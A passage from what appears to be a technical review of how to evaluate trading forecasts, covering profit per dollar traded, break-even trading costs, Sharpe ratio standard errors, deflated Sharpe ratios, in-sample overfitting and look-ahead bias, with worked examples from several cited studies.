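*A Linear Transportation L^p Distance for Pattern Recognition* reports the same quantity as "PnL per trade". The usual conversion of 4 basis points a day to about 10 percent a year applies to returns on dollars held. A strategy that earns 4 basis points per dollar traded makes about 20 percent a year if it trades two dollars a day for each dollar it holds, and about 2 percent if it trades 20 cents.

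Profit per dollar traded in the literal sense divides by the value bought and sold:

$$\frac{\sum_t \pi_t}{\sum_t |w_t - w_{t-1}|}$$

With several assets, the denominator adds up the changes in every position. Switching from one dollar long to one dollar short counts as two dollars, because the trader sells the first dollar and then sells another short. Keeping the position counts as zero. (Strictly, holding the stake at exactly one dollar takes a small trade whenever the price moves, but for the asset in the running example this averages less than a cent a day.)

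In the options study, the literal profit per dollar traded is half the reported figure. The strategy buys or sells at the close and reverses the trade at the next morning's opening price, so it trades two dollars for every dollar staked, even when the signal doesn't change.

### The break-even cost

Suppose two strategies each earn 2 basis points a day on a one-dollar position. One switches between long and short every day and the other every ten days. Trading costs 1.5 basis points per dollar traded.

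| | Switches daily | Switches every ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per day, before costs (basis points) | 2 | 2 |
| Dollars traded per day | 2 | 0.2 |
| Profit per dollar traded (basis points) | 1 | 10 |
| Cost per day (basis points) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Profit per day, after costs (basis points) | −1 | +1.7 |

Under the definition used for OFTER, both strategies score 2, although one loses money after costs and the other keeps most of its profit.

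*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) writes profit after costs as $\pi_t - c\,\tau_t$, where $c$ is the cost per dollar traded and $\tau_t$ is turnover, the sum of the absolute changes in position. Setting the total to zero gives the break-even cost, the highest cost at which the strategy doesn't lose money:

$$c^* = \frac{\text{mean}(\pi_t)}{\text{mean}(\tau_t)}$$

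Profit per dollar traded is the profit before trading costs, divided by the dollar value of the trades. A researcher can report it without assuming anything about trading costs, and readers can compare it with their own costs.

It also gives a shortcut for the Sharpe ratio. If turnover is steady, costs lower the average profit but hardly change its standard deviation, so

$$\text{SR}_{\text{net}} \approx \text{SR}\left(1 - \frac{c}{c^*}\right)$$

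Using the formula correctly requires knowing how a paper defines turnover and costs. Some papers define turnover as purchases plus sales, while others use "one-way" turnover, which usually covers only one of the two. Costs can be per trade or per round trip of buying and selling. Mixing these conventions makes the break-even cost wrong by a factor of two.

The running example does not determine turnover, since forecasts with a correlation of 0.02 can change quickly or slowly. Let $\phi$ be the correlation between the forecast and its value on the previous day, and let successive forecasts be jointly normal. The forecast then changes sign on a fraction $\arccos(\phi)/\pi$ of days, by the same argument that gave the hit rate. The sign strategy trades two dollars on each of those days.

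| Day-to-day correlation of the forecast | Days with a switch | Dollars traded per day | Profit per dollar traded (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 0.29 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 0.09 | 17.7 |

All three forecasts have the same R², correlation, hit rate and Sharpe ratio before costs, but the slowest breaks even at trading costs eleven times as high as the fastest does.

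### OFTER's results for ten funds

The table gives Michael and colleagues' results for their best variant, OFTER-DR, which first compresses the inputs into a smaller set of combinations of them. The portfolios run from Q1, with all ten funds, to Q5, with only the two that have the largest forecasts. The last column can be calculated from the other two scores, and its plausible values confirm that the profits are in basis points.

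| Portfolio | Funds held | Yearly Sharpe ratio | Profit per dollar held | Implied daily standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 10 | 1.62 | 2.35 | 23 |
| Q2 | 8 | 1.70 | 2.61 | 24 |
| Q3 | 6 | 1.23 | 2.19 | 28 |
| Q4 | 4 | 1.26 | 2.44 | 31 |
| Q5 | 2 | 1.26 | 3.77 | 47 |

From Q1 to Q5, profit per dollar rises by 60 percent while the standard deviation doubles, so the Sharpe ratio falls by 22 percent. Some of this would happen with any set of forecasts. With many independent assets and jointly normal forecasts and returns, the fifth with the largest forecasts would earn 2.2 times the average profit per dollar. The standard deviation would also rise by a factor of 2.2, the square root of 5, because there are a fifth as many assets to average over. Concentrating on the largest forecasts would therefore raise profit per dollar but barely change the Sharpe ratio, which also accounts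 for the lost diversification.

OFTER's profit rose by less than this benchmark, which suggests that the size of its forecasts was a weak guide to confidence. The rise was also uneven. The portfolio averages imply that the two funds with the largest forecasts earned 3.8 basis points, and the next four pairs earned 1.1, 1.7, 3.8 and 1.3. Each figure has a sampling error of roughly 1 basis point, so the pattern may be mostly noise.

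The next table compares the methods. OFTER-FT transforms each input to bring it closer to the return it predicts, and OFTER-DR-FT combines both steps. The other methods shown are GRU (a recurrent neural network), random forests, a support vector machine and LASSO.

| Method | Q1 Sharpe ratio | Q1 profit per dollar held | Q5 Sharpe ratio | Q5 profit per dollar held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFTER-DR | 1.62 | 2.35 | 1.26 | 3.77 |
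| OFTER-DR-FT | 1.47 | 2.13 | 0.83 | 2.37 |
| OFTER-FT | 1.14 | 1.74 | 0.49 | 1.55 |
| OFTER | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 1.46 |
| GRU | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Random forests | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Support vector machine | −0.37 | −0.53 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| LASSO | −0.89 | −1.29 | −1.00 | −3.16 |

Within Q1, profit and Sharpe ratio rank these methods in the same order. Every method stakes one dollar on the same funds, so their profits are about equally volatile. In Q5 the methods choose different funds, and the support vector machine ranks third by Sharpe ratio but fifth by profit, presumably because its largest forecasts are for less volatile funds.

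The paper doesn't report turnover, so readers can't calculate break-even costs from it. We can make a rough estimate if we assume that forecasts are unrelated from one day to the next, and that SPY's tenth of the Q1 portfolio stays idle because its excess return is always zero. Q1 then trades about 90 cents a day for each dollar held, since each of the other nine funds switches sides half the time. Q5 trades about 1.78 dollars, because it also has to replace funds that drop out of the top two. Profit per dollar traded would be about 2.6 basis points for Q1 and 2.1 for Q5, so Q5, the more concentrated portfolio, would earn more per dollar held but less per dollar traded.

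### What trading costs

*Trading Costs* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2018) reports the largest published measurement of trading costs. It uses 1.7 trillion dollars of real trades in 21 developed stock markets by AQR, the large investment manager where all three worked. Its cost estimates are about a tenth of those in earlier studies. According to Swedroe's *Trading Cost Truths*, the trades ran from August 1998 to June 2016 and covered almost 10,000 stocks. The main result, as quoted in Alpha Architect's *the best research paper ever written on trading costs*, is an average price impact of just under 9 basis points for trades completed within a day. Price impact is the amount by which a trader's own order moves the price against them. Only 1.26 basis points of it reversed over the next 24 hours.

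At 9 basis points, the sign strategy in the running example would break even only if it switched sides about once every eleven days.

Costs also depend on the size of the order. Goyal, Jegadeesh and Wu (2025), in *Price Impact in Closing Auctions, Opening Auctions, and Continuous Markets*, measured price impact in the auctions that set US closing prices from 2012 to 2021. They compared the closing price with the last price before the exchange published the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Impact grew with the square root of the imbalance. An order worth 1 percent of a stock's average daily volume moved the price by 17.7 basis points. An earlier model, which assumed that impact grew in proportion to the imbalance, had estimated 2.35 basis points.

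Under the square-root rule, an order a quarter of the size has half the impact. A trader who can afford only 1.6 basis points could therefore trade about 0.008 percent of daily volume, or about 8,000 dollars in a stock with a daily volume of 100 million. This calculation uses the average estimate without adjustment, and large companies' shares are cheaper to trade than the average. Even so, a break-even cost also limits order size, so a forecast might be profitable for a small investor and worthless to a large fund.

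Strategies that trade less often pay far less in trading costs. Goyal and colleagues estimate that long-short portfolios based on accounting ratios, which change once a year, cost 17 to 41 basis points a year to trade. The daily switcher in the worked example would pay about 750 basis points a year, even at the much lower cost of 1.5 basis points per dollar traded.

### Should the score include costs?

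Researchers who leave out trading costs want to measure the forecast alone. The cost of a trade depends on who trades, how much, when and in which market, and none of this changes how much information the forecast contains about the return. To judge "pure predictive efficacy", Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026) set costs to zero in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, their study of futures, which are contracts to trade an asset at a later date. They argue that a single assumed cost would distort comparisons between assets as different as short-term interest rates and farm products.

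There are other reasons to measure profit before trading costs. Someone who has to buy shares this week anyway can use a daily forecast to choose the day at no extra cost. Researchers who treat a steady loss as a sign of information, as Michael and colleagues do with options data, also need to leave out costs. With costs, a weak forecast and its exact opposite can both lose money, so a loss is no longer a sign of information.

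Research on stock returns often leaves out costs. CXO Advisory's *Overview of Equity Return Predictors* summarises a 2012 survey by Green, Hand and Zhang of 333 published signals, with all returns given before costs. It warns that costs vary between signals and could change their ranking.

A score that ignores trading costs favours fast signals. For a given correlation per bet, a forecast that makes a new bet every day has a higher yearly Sharpe ratio than one that makes a new bet every month, and the score doesn't subtract the cost of the extra trading. Traders also compete away patterns that earn more than they cost to exploit and leave the others alone, so a search for the highest profit before costs will tend to find patterns that survive because nobody can trade them profitably. Some of these patterns may not be real movements in value. If a stock's last trade of the day is sometimes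 at the buyers' price and sometimes at the sellers', its recorded returns tend to reverse, and a model can learn to predict the reversals. The profit would come from the gap between the two prices, which a real trader has to pay.

The opening price that the options strategy relies on raises a similar doubt, since Goyal and colleagues find that opening auctions are illiquid.

Reporting the break-even cost avoids most of the conflict, because it needs no assumption about costs and still reflects how fast a signal is. But the break-even cost depends on the trading rule as well as the forecast. In the running example with a fresh forecast every day, the sign strategy earns 1.6 basis points a day and trades one dollar, leaving 0.1 after a cost of 1.5. If the trader instead keeps yesterday's position unless today's forecast is among the largest fifth, average profit falls to 0.7 basis points, because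 the position held over on the other days earns nothing on average. Turnover falls to 20 cents a day, so 0.4 remains after costs and the break-even cost rises from 1.6 to 3.5. The forecast is the same in both cases, so a low break-even cost under the plain sign strategy does not prove that a forecast is useless.

### Do costs change which model ranks first?

*Benchmarking Deep Time Series Models for Equity Portfolios* (Zhang, Cheng and Leung, 2026) compares 15 forecasting models. Each day from March 2020 to December 2024, the simulated trader bought the 10% of American stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the 10% with the lowest. The table gives the annualized Sharpe ratio of five models at different trading costs. Each break-even cost is the reported return divided by turnover.

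| Model | Daily turnover | No costs | 10 basis points | 20 | 30 | 50 | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with shrinkage | 0.72 | 3.88 | 2.23 | 0.60 | −1.04 | −4.30 | 24 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 1.18 | 2.48 | 0.08 | −2.32 | −4.72 | −9.49 | 10 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 51 |
| Transformer, first version | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 61 |
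| Transformer, second version | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 46 |

The two linear models lead by a wide margin before costs and have the lowest break-even costs. The regression with shrinkage, which pulls its coefficients towards zero, draws level with the LSTM at about 20 basis points. The first transformer passes the LSTM at about 36. The shortcut for the Sharpe ratio after costs reproduces the table closely. (Zhang and colleagues use one-way turnover, so the break-even figures may be up to twice the profit per dollar traded as defined above.)

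They also passed the forecasts to an optimiser that limited turnover, position sizes and exposure to the market and to single industries. At 20 basis points, all five models then had negative Sharpe ratios.

The ranking can change this much because turnover differs by a factor of twelve between the models. Costs affect the order less when models trade at similar rates. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (2025) varies one tuning parameter of a single model, and the settings keep essentially the same order after costs. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) compares ordinary neural networks with residual ones, which have extra connections that skip layers. At costs of 10 and 50 basis points per dollar traded, the residual networks' lead in Sharpe ratio grows, although the two types have similar turnover at a given depth. Costs lower the Sharpe ratio by $c\tau/\sigma$,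 where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of profit. The residual networks' smaller drop at similar turnover therefore suggests that their profits were more volatile, which is normally a disadvantage.

The futures study is harder to interpret. Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues report that the leading models keep their order at costs from 0.5 to 5 basis points, and that futures typically cost about 1 basis point or less to trade. VLSTM, their best model before costs, returned 24.0 percent a year with a turnover of 967, and xLSTM returned 17.9 percent with a turnover of 483. If turnover is a yearly multiple of capital, VLSTM breaks even at a cost of 2.5 basis points and xLSTM at 3.7, and xLSTM should return more than VLSTM once costs exceed about 1.3. That fits their remark that xLSTM tolerates costs best, but it doesn't fit their claim that the order holds up to 5 basis points. At that cost, both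 models would lose money.

Their results for single contracts show why an average break-even cost needs careful interpretation. For VLSTM, lumber, oats and milk futures had break-even costs above 20 basis points, while two-year US government bonds had very small ones. But lumber, oats and milk are expensive to trade and the bonds are very cheap to trade, so a higher break-even cost doesn't necessarily mean more profit in practice.

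Low turnover does not guarantee high profit either. *OpenPM* (2026) gave language models a portfolio to manage over 44 daily rebalancings. The two models that traded most lost 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points to costs and fell behind SPY, which returned 5.8 percent. The model that traded least returned only 4.2 percent after costs. Each model was run only once, so their order could easily have been different.

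*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* shows how the averaging method can make weak forecasts look better. Its eleven stock-ranking models replace 34 to 72 percent of each side of the portfolio every day. With all results pooled, ten models lose money even before costs, and the other breaks even at a trading cost of 0.49 basis points. Averaging the break-even costs of the separate test runs gives 1.6 to 5.0 basis points, because that average includes only the roughly half of runs that made money before costs.

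## How much data does a Sharpe ratio need?

When Zhang, Cheng and Leung compared models for trading American stocks, their LSTM had a Sharpe ratio of 0.98 before costs and their first transformer had 0.71. Both figures come from a single period of less than five years. Another five years would have given different figures, and the transformer might have had the higher one.

### The standard error

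Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far an estimated ratio typically strays from the true one. If $T$ profits are independent and normally distributed, with a ratio of $\text{SR}$ per period, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\text{SR}^2/2}{T}}$$

The 1 reflects error in the average profit, and $\text{SR}^2/2$ reflects error in the standard deviation of profits. The second term hardly matters for daily data, since it raises the standard error by only 0.6 percent even at a yearly ratio of 2.5. The standard error of the yearly ratio is therefore almost exactly $1/\sqrt{Y}$ for $Y$ years of data. It is 0.45 with five years, 0.32 with ten and 0.20 with twenty-five.

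In the running example, the proportional strategy has a true yearly ratio of 0.32. In 95 percent of five-year tests, the measured ratio would fall between about −0.6 and 1.2. Real data give similarly wide ranges. For the American stock market from 2011 to 2020, *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.37 to 1.64. The market's ratio since 1871 is at the bottom of that interval.

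Recording the same strategy's profits hourly instead of daily would not help, because the error depends on the number of years, not the number of observations. A strategy is easier to assess only if its true ratio is higher.

### Skewed, heavy-tailed and autocorrelated profits

Profits are rarely normal. If $g_3$ is their skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and $g_4$ their kurtosis, the standard error becomes

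$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - g_3\,\text{SR} + \frac{g_4-1}{4}\,\text{SR}^2}{T}}$$

Heavy tails alone have little effect on the standard error with daily data, because the kurtosis is multiplied by the square of the daily Sharpe ratio, which is small. The profits of the proportional strategy in the running example have a kurtosis of about 9 but almost no skewness, and the adjustment changes the standard error by less than 0.1 percent. Negative skewness matters more. A strategy that earns small, steady gains and occasionally suffers a large loss might have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. At a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5, its standard error is 23 percent larger than the simple formula gives.

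Both formulas assume that the profit on one day is unrelated to the profit on the next. If the correlation between successive profits is 0.1 and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the standard error of the average profit is about 11 percent larger, and a t-statistic of 4.0 drops to 3.6. For the same reason, Lo warns against annualising monthly ratios by multiplying them by $\sqrt{12}$. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) derives an approximation that allows for both non-normal and autocorrelated profits.

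Volatility clustering, in which turbulent days follow turbulent days, complicates the estimate further. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the error for a standard model of clustering. It shows that the usual rule, that four times as much data halves the error, holds only if the average squared return converges at the same rate, which it doesn't when returns have extremely heavy tails.

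### Forty-three years

Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019), in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, state that a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data to show with 99.9 percent confidence that it is better than noise. This follows from the standard error, because a two-sided test at that level requires a t-statistic of 3.29, and $(3.29/0.5)^2$ is about 43. A test at two standard errors would need only 16 years.

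For the running example's ratio of 0.32, reaching the 99.9 percent level would take about 107 years of data. Rej and colleagues, who all worked at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, note that ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 are common for what a new strategy adds to an existing trend-following portfolio. Funds therefore regularly decide on strategies without enough historical data to confirm them at that level.

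These figures are also optimistic, because a strategy whose true ratio is exactly 0.5 will have a measured ratio below 0.5 half of the time. After 43 years, it therefore has only an even chance of passing the test. López de Prado and colleagues list ignoring statistical power in this way as one of five common errors in using the ratio.

### Comparing two strategies

To compare two strategies, a researcher needs the standard error of the difference between their ratios. It depends on the correlation $\kappa$ between their profits, because strategies that win and lose on the same days share much of their luck. The approximation in *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* implies that

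$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\kappa)}{Y}}$$

Suppose two strategies have true yearly Sharpe ratios of 1.0 and 1.3. The table shows how long it takes for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

| Correlation between profits | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the worse strategy still has a 25 percent chance of looking better after five years. Detecting the difference with 80 percent probability would take 87 years instead of 44.

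Researchers need less data to compare two forecasts if they test both on the same assets and days with the same trading rule. Profits from similar models are then highly correlated, and the luck they share cancels out. For the LSTM's lead of 0.27 over the transformer to reach two standard errors, their profits would need a correlation of about 0.96. The gap of 1.40 between the two linear regressions in the same comparison is significant even if their profits are uncorrelated.

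### The best of many worthless strategies

The calculations so far assume that the researcher chose the strategy before seeing its results. Usually a researcher tries many and reports the best. Among $N$ independent strategies with no real profit, the highest yearly ratio will on average be about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

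Here $\gamma$ is Euler's constant, about 0.577, $e$ is about 2.718, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The bracketed term grows slowly with $N$, from 1.6 for ten strategies to 2.5 for a hundred and 3.3 for a thousand.

| Worthless strategies tried | Best ratio, 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
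| 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.03 | 0.73 |

With five years of data, trying 45 worthless strategies is enough for the best of them to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.0. A computer can test 45 variants of a trading rule in seconds.

*OFTER* reports 60 ratios, for 12 methods and 5 portfolios, over a test period of about six years. The standard error is 0.41. If all 60 strategies were independent and had a true ratio of zero, we would expect the best to have a measured ratio of about 0.95. The paper's best method has a ratio of 1.62 for its Q1 portfolio and 1.70 for its Q2 portfolio, the highest in the table.

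The 60 strategies are not independent. Every method trades the same ten funds, and each larger portfolio contains the smaller ones. The 15 ratios of the three linear methods all lie between −0.73 and −1.19, so they are closer to one experiment than to fifteen. If every pair of strategies had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best ratio would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.5}$, falling to 0.67. This is because luck that all the strategies share does not separate the best from the rest, though it can raise or lower every ratio in the table.

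A single worthless strategy has about a 0.004 percent chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 over six years. The chance that at least one of 60 does so is at most 60 times that, or about 0.2 percent, however correlated the strategies are. Choosing the best of the reported strategies therefore doesn't explain the result.

Michael and colleagues also tried methods that are not in the table. They report that averaging the candidate models' forecasts did worse than picking the best past performer, and that other ways of compressing the inputs brought no improvement. Even so, they would have needed to try about 15,000 independent worthless strategies for the best to reach a Sharpe ratio of 1.62 on average. This calculation does not rule out a flaw in the simulation, which would inflate the ratio however few strategies they tried.

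### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) turns the same idea into a test that also allows for profits that are not normally distributed.

1. Count the trials, $N$, including those that nobody published, and calculate the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios.
2. Multiply that standard deviation by the bracket in the formula for the best of $N$ strategies. The result, $\text{SR}_0$, is the ratio that the best trial would be expected to show by luck.
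3. Subtract $\text{SR}_0$ from the selected strategy's ratio and divide by the standard error, adjusted for skewness and kurtosis.
4. Convert the result into a probability with the cumulative normal distribution.

With all ratios per period, the formula is

$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\text{SR}-\text{SR}_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g_3\,\text{SR}+\frac{g_4-1}{4}\,\text{SR}^2}}\right)$$

*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post with code for the calculation, considers a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 that is the best of 100 trials. If the backtest lasted five years, the trials' yearly ratios had a variance of 0.5, and profits had a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, then the hurdle $\text{SR}_0$ is 1.79 and the deflated ratio is 90 percent. The strategy therefore fails a test at the 95 percent level, although its ratio is 4.5 standard errors above zero.

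The first step is the weak point. The table applies the test to OFTER's Sharpe ratio of 1.62, assuming normally distributed profits. It uses either the spread of ratios that noise alone would produce, 0.41, or the actual spread of the 60 ratios, 0.83. It counts either every portfolio as a trial or only the 12 methods.

| Trials | Spread of ratios | Hurdle | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
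| 60 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 95% |
| 60 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 99% |
| 12 | 0.83 | 1.38 | 72% |

The actual spread of Sharpe ratios across trials is the standard choice, but here it probably makes the threshold too high. The spread is wide partly because the linear methods lost money steadily while the OFTER variants made money, so real differences between methods get counted as luck. A researcher can group trials with highly correlated profits and count each group as one trial, but has to choose the correlation cutoff. Anyone who reports a deflated ratio should therefore also report the number of trials and the spread used to calculate it.

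A deflated ratio of 95 percent means that a strategy with a true ratio of $\text{SR}_0$ would do worse than the observed result 95 percent of the time. It does not mean that the strategy has a 95 percent chance of being genuine. Suppose one in twenty ideas is genuine, and a test passes 80 percent of genuine ideas and 5 percent of worthless ones. Of 1,000 ideas, 40 genuine and about 48 worthless ones would pass, so more than half of those that passed would be worthless. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, recommend methods that estimate this share directly.

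### Estimating what is left after selection

An investor who has already chosen the best strategy wants to know what ratio to expect from it. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, from June 2026, compares nine estimators for this purpose in simulations. The best overall was the James–Stein estimator, which pulls each ratio toward the average of all the ratios tried. If $\widehat{\text{SR}}_i$ are the $N$ estimated yearly ratios, $\overline{\text{SR}}$ is their average and $\widehat{\text{SR}}_{\max}$ is the highest, the estimate is

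$$\overline{\text{SR}} + s\left(\widehat{\text{SR}}_{\max}-\overline{\text{SR}}\right), \qquad s = 1 - \frac{(N-2)/Y}{\sum_i\left(\widehat{\text{SR}}_i-\overline{\text{SR}}\right)^2}$$

with $s$ set to zero if the formula gives a negative value. The fraction compares the variance that noise would cause, $1/Y$, with the variance actually observed. If noise explains all of the variation, the best estimate is the plain average. If the ratios vary much more than noise would allow, the estimator leaves the highest almost unchanged.

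In the OFTER table, the average ratio is 0.17 and $s$ is 0.76, which reduces the 1.62 to about 1.27. This correction for selection is probably too severe, since the formula assumes independent strategies. Correlated strategies share some of their noise, so noise explains less of the differences between them.

The simulations also compare researchers who have each chosen their best strategy after a different number of trials. Across 60,000 simulations with independent returns, the rank correlation between the James–Stein estimate and the chosen strategy's true ratio was 0.76. For the raw ratio it was only 0.21, because a high raw ratio may simply result from many trials. Subtracting the expected maximum, the correction used in the deflated ratio, gave a correlation of 0.62.

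The advantage was smaller when returns were correlated. In a second set of 96,000 simulations, the figures were 0.48 for James–Stein and 0.27 for the raw ratio. When the correlation between strategies was above 0.75, the raw ratio did best, at 0.46 against 0.32. Variants of a single trading rule are often that highly correlated, so the correction is most useful for comparing distinct ideas.

### From in-sample to out-of-sample

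A researcher who fits a model with many coefficients is also choosing among strategies, since every set of coefficients defines one. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, calculate how much of the ratio on the fitting data survives on new data. In their model, $p$ signals predict the returns of each of $m$ assets, so ordinary least squares estimates $pm$ coefficients from $T$ days. The trader then holds the mean-variance portfolio for a risk aversion of 1. If its average profit on new data is $A$,

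$$\text{average profit in-sample} = A + \frac{pm}{T}, \qquad \text{average profit out-of-sample} = A$$

The extra profit arises because the estimated coefficients fit some of the noise in the same days the model then trades. On new days the noise is different, so the extra profit disappears. In the running example, $p$ and $m$ are both 1 and $A$ is 0.0004. With ten years of data, $1/T$ is also 0.0004, so half of the in-sample profit comes from fitting noise.

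Estimation error also makes positions more variable, which lowers the out-of-sample ratio below the true one. For one asset and one signal, Jacquier and colleagues approximate the ratio per period as

$$\text{SR}_{\text{out}} \approx \frac{\beta^2}{\sqrt{2\beta^4+\left(1+\frac{2}{T-2}\right)\beta^2+\frac{1}{T-2}}}$$

where $\beta$ is the slope when the signal and the noise have the same standard deviation. With a $\beta$ of 0.02 and ten years of data, this gives a yearly ratio of 0.22, compared with a true ratio of 0.32. Their matching formula gives 0.45 in-sample. That is too high for this simple case, because it divides the average profit by the square root of the average variance, and so gives extra weight to histories with a large estimated slope. Since the size of a single slope doesn't affect the Sharpe ratio, a direct calculation gives 0.37 in-sample and the same 0.22 out-of-sample.

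The formulas are more accurate for large models, where the damage is also greater. If none of the signals predicts anything, they imply an in-sample yearly ratio of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of coefficients}}{\text{years of data}}}$$

Jacquier and colleagues tested their results on simulated returns resembling those of 12 commodity futures. Each asset had 37 predictors, so the model had to fit 444 coefficients on ten years of data. Worthless signals would have produced an in-sample Sharpe ratio of about 6.7. The simulated signals had some real value, and the ratio averaged 8.2 in-sample and 3.1 over the following three years, so 38 percent of it remained, though the paper's introduction puts the figure at 30 percent. When they forced all assets to share the same three coefficients, the ratio was 0.9 in-sample and 0.6 afterwards.

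A simpler formula gives nearly the same answer. Paulsen and Söhl (2017), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, estimate the out-of-sample ratio from the in-sample ratio alone:

$$\text{SR}_{\text{out}} \approx \text{SR}_{\text{in}} - \frac{k}{Y\,\text{SR}_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, not counting the overall size of the positions. With five parameters and ten years of data, the formula reduces an in-sample ratio of 1 to 0.5. For the commodity model, $k$ is 443 and the formula reduces 8.2 to 2.8, close to the simulated 3.1. The formula also helps decide whether to use a larger model. In the first example, going from five parameters to ten raises the adjusted ratio only if the in-sample ratio rises from 1 to more than 1.28.

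Jacquier and colleagues then drew five million random combinations of predictors and periods from real data on 39 monthly predictors of the American stock market, from 1926 to 2024. On average, the share of the in-sample ratio that remained out of sample fell with more predictors and rose with more data. The agreement with their formulas is only a partial test, because they set the signal strength in each draw so that the formula reproduced the observed out-of-sample ratio, which left only the in-sample ratio free to disagree.

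None of these formulas accounts for the changes that a researcher makes by hand. Rej and colleagues model a researcher who needs a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 to get a strategy approved and keeps adjusting it until it passes. Each adjustment reverses the positions in a small, randomly chosen share of the history, which improves the backtest but not future performance. For true ratios of 0.3 to 0.5, they find that the backtested ratio is about twice the ratio the strategy later achieves, which matches a common rule of thumb in the industry. A longer history does not solve the problem, because the researcher stops adjusting at 0.7 however much data there is. For a true ratio of 0.4 and adjustments that reverse 5 percent of the history, the backtested ratio approaches 1.9 times the later one as the data grow.

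### Look-ahead

A simulation has look-ahead bias when its trades use information that nobody had at the time. The simplest case is testing a model on the data used to fit it, and the commodity study measures this effect on real prices from 1998 to 2023. The model with 444 coefficients had a Sharpe ratio of 3.6 on its fitting data and 0.3 on later data, while the ratio for the model with three shared coefficients fell from 0.7 to 0.5. Market changes may explain some of the drop, but they would have affected both models. The difference between 0.5 and 0.3 is too small to rank the models, since even 25 years of testing would leave a standard error of 0.2 in each ratio.

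Look-ahead is usually less obvious. A researcher may simulate trading today's largest companies ten years ago, which leaves out companies that have since failed. Economic statistics may come from a database that has replaced the first published figures with revised ones. Many researchers also standardise their inputs with the average and standard deviation of the whole sample, including the test period. Jacquier and colleagues do this in their stock market study, where it is harmless because ordinary least squares with an intercept makes the same forecasts however the inputs are shifted or rescaled. It could matter with a penalised regression or a neural network.

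The simulation in *OFTER* may use future information in two ways. Its inputs include the day's closing returns and full trading volume, but it trades at that same closing price, so a real trader would have to calculate the forecast before the inputs existed. Repeating the simulation with trades at the next day's prices would show how much this matters. The algorithm also begins by fitting a standard time-series model to the returns and, as written, uses the whole series rather than just the first 70 percent. This probably had little effect, since the step applies only if a strict test finds that returns depend on their own past.

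Machine learning has added a source of look-ahead that is much harder to remove. A language model trained on text from 2025 has information about the market crash of March 2020 in its parameters. If a researcher gives it news from February 2020 and asks for a forecast, the forecast may use that information, even if the researcher tells the model to ignore later events. General-purpose forecasting models have the same problem if their training data include the price series on which researchers test them.

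A model can produce a convincing result by memorizing the market's direction on a small fraction of days. Suppose a model has no forecasting skill but has memorized the direction on one day in fifty, and its forecasts on the other days are random. With the running example's returns, a trader who follows its signs earns 2 percent of the average absolute return, or 1.6 basis points a day. The sign strategy earns the same amount from a genuine forecast with a correlation of 0.02. If the model has memorized one day in ten, the yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1.3.

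The safest remedy is to test a model only on data from after its training ended, but this leaves a short test. With one year of data, the standard error of the yearly ratio is 1.0. With six months it is 1.4, so a strategy would need a ratio of 2.8 to be two standard errors above zero. For the 44 daily rebalancings in *OpenPM*, the standard error is 2.4. Researchers can lengthen the test by training a separate model for each year on only earlier data, which takes a lot of computation for large models. They can also remove names and dates from the text to hide the period from the model, although distinctive events may still reveal it.

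## Do error measures and profits rank real forecasts differently?

Measured profits are so noisy that an error measure and a profit measure will sometimes rank the same forecasts differently by chance. To show that the two measures systematically disagree, a study of real forecasts has to find more disagreement than chance would produce, and few studies test for this.

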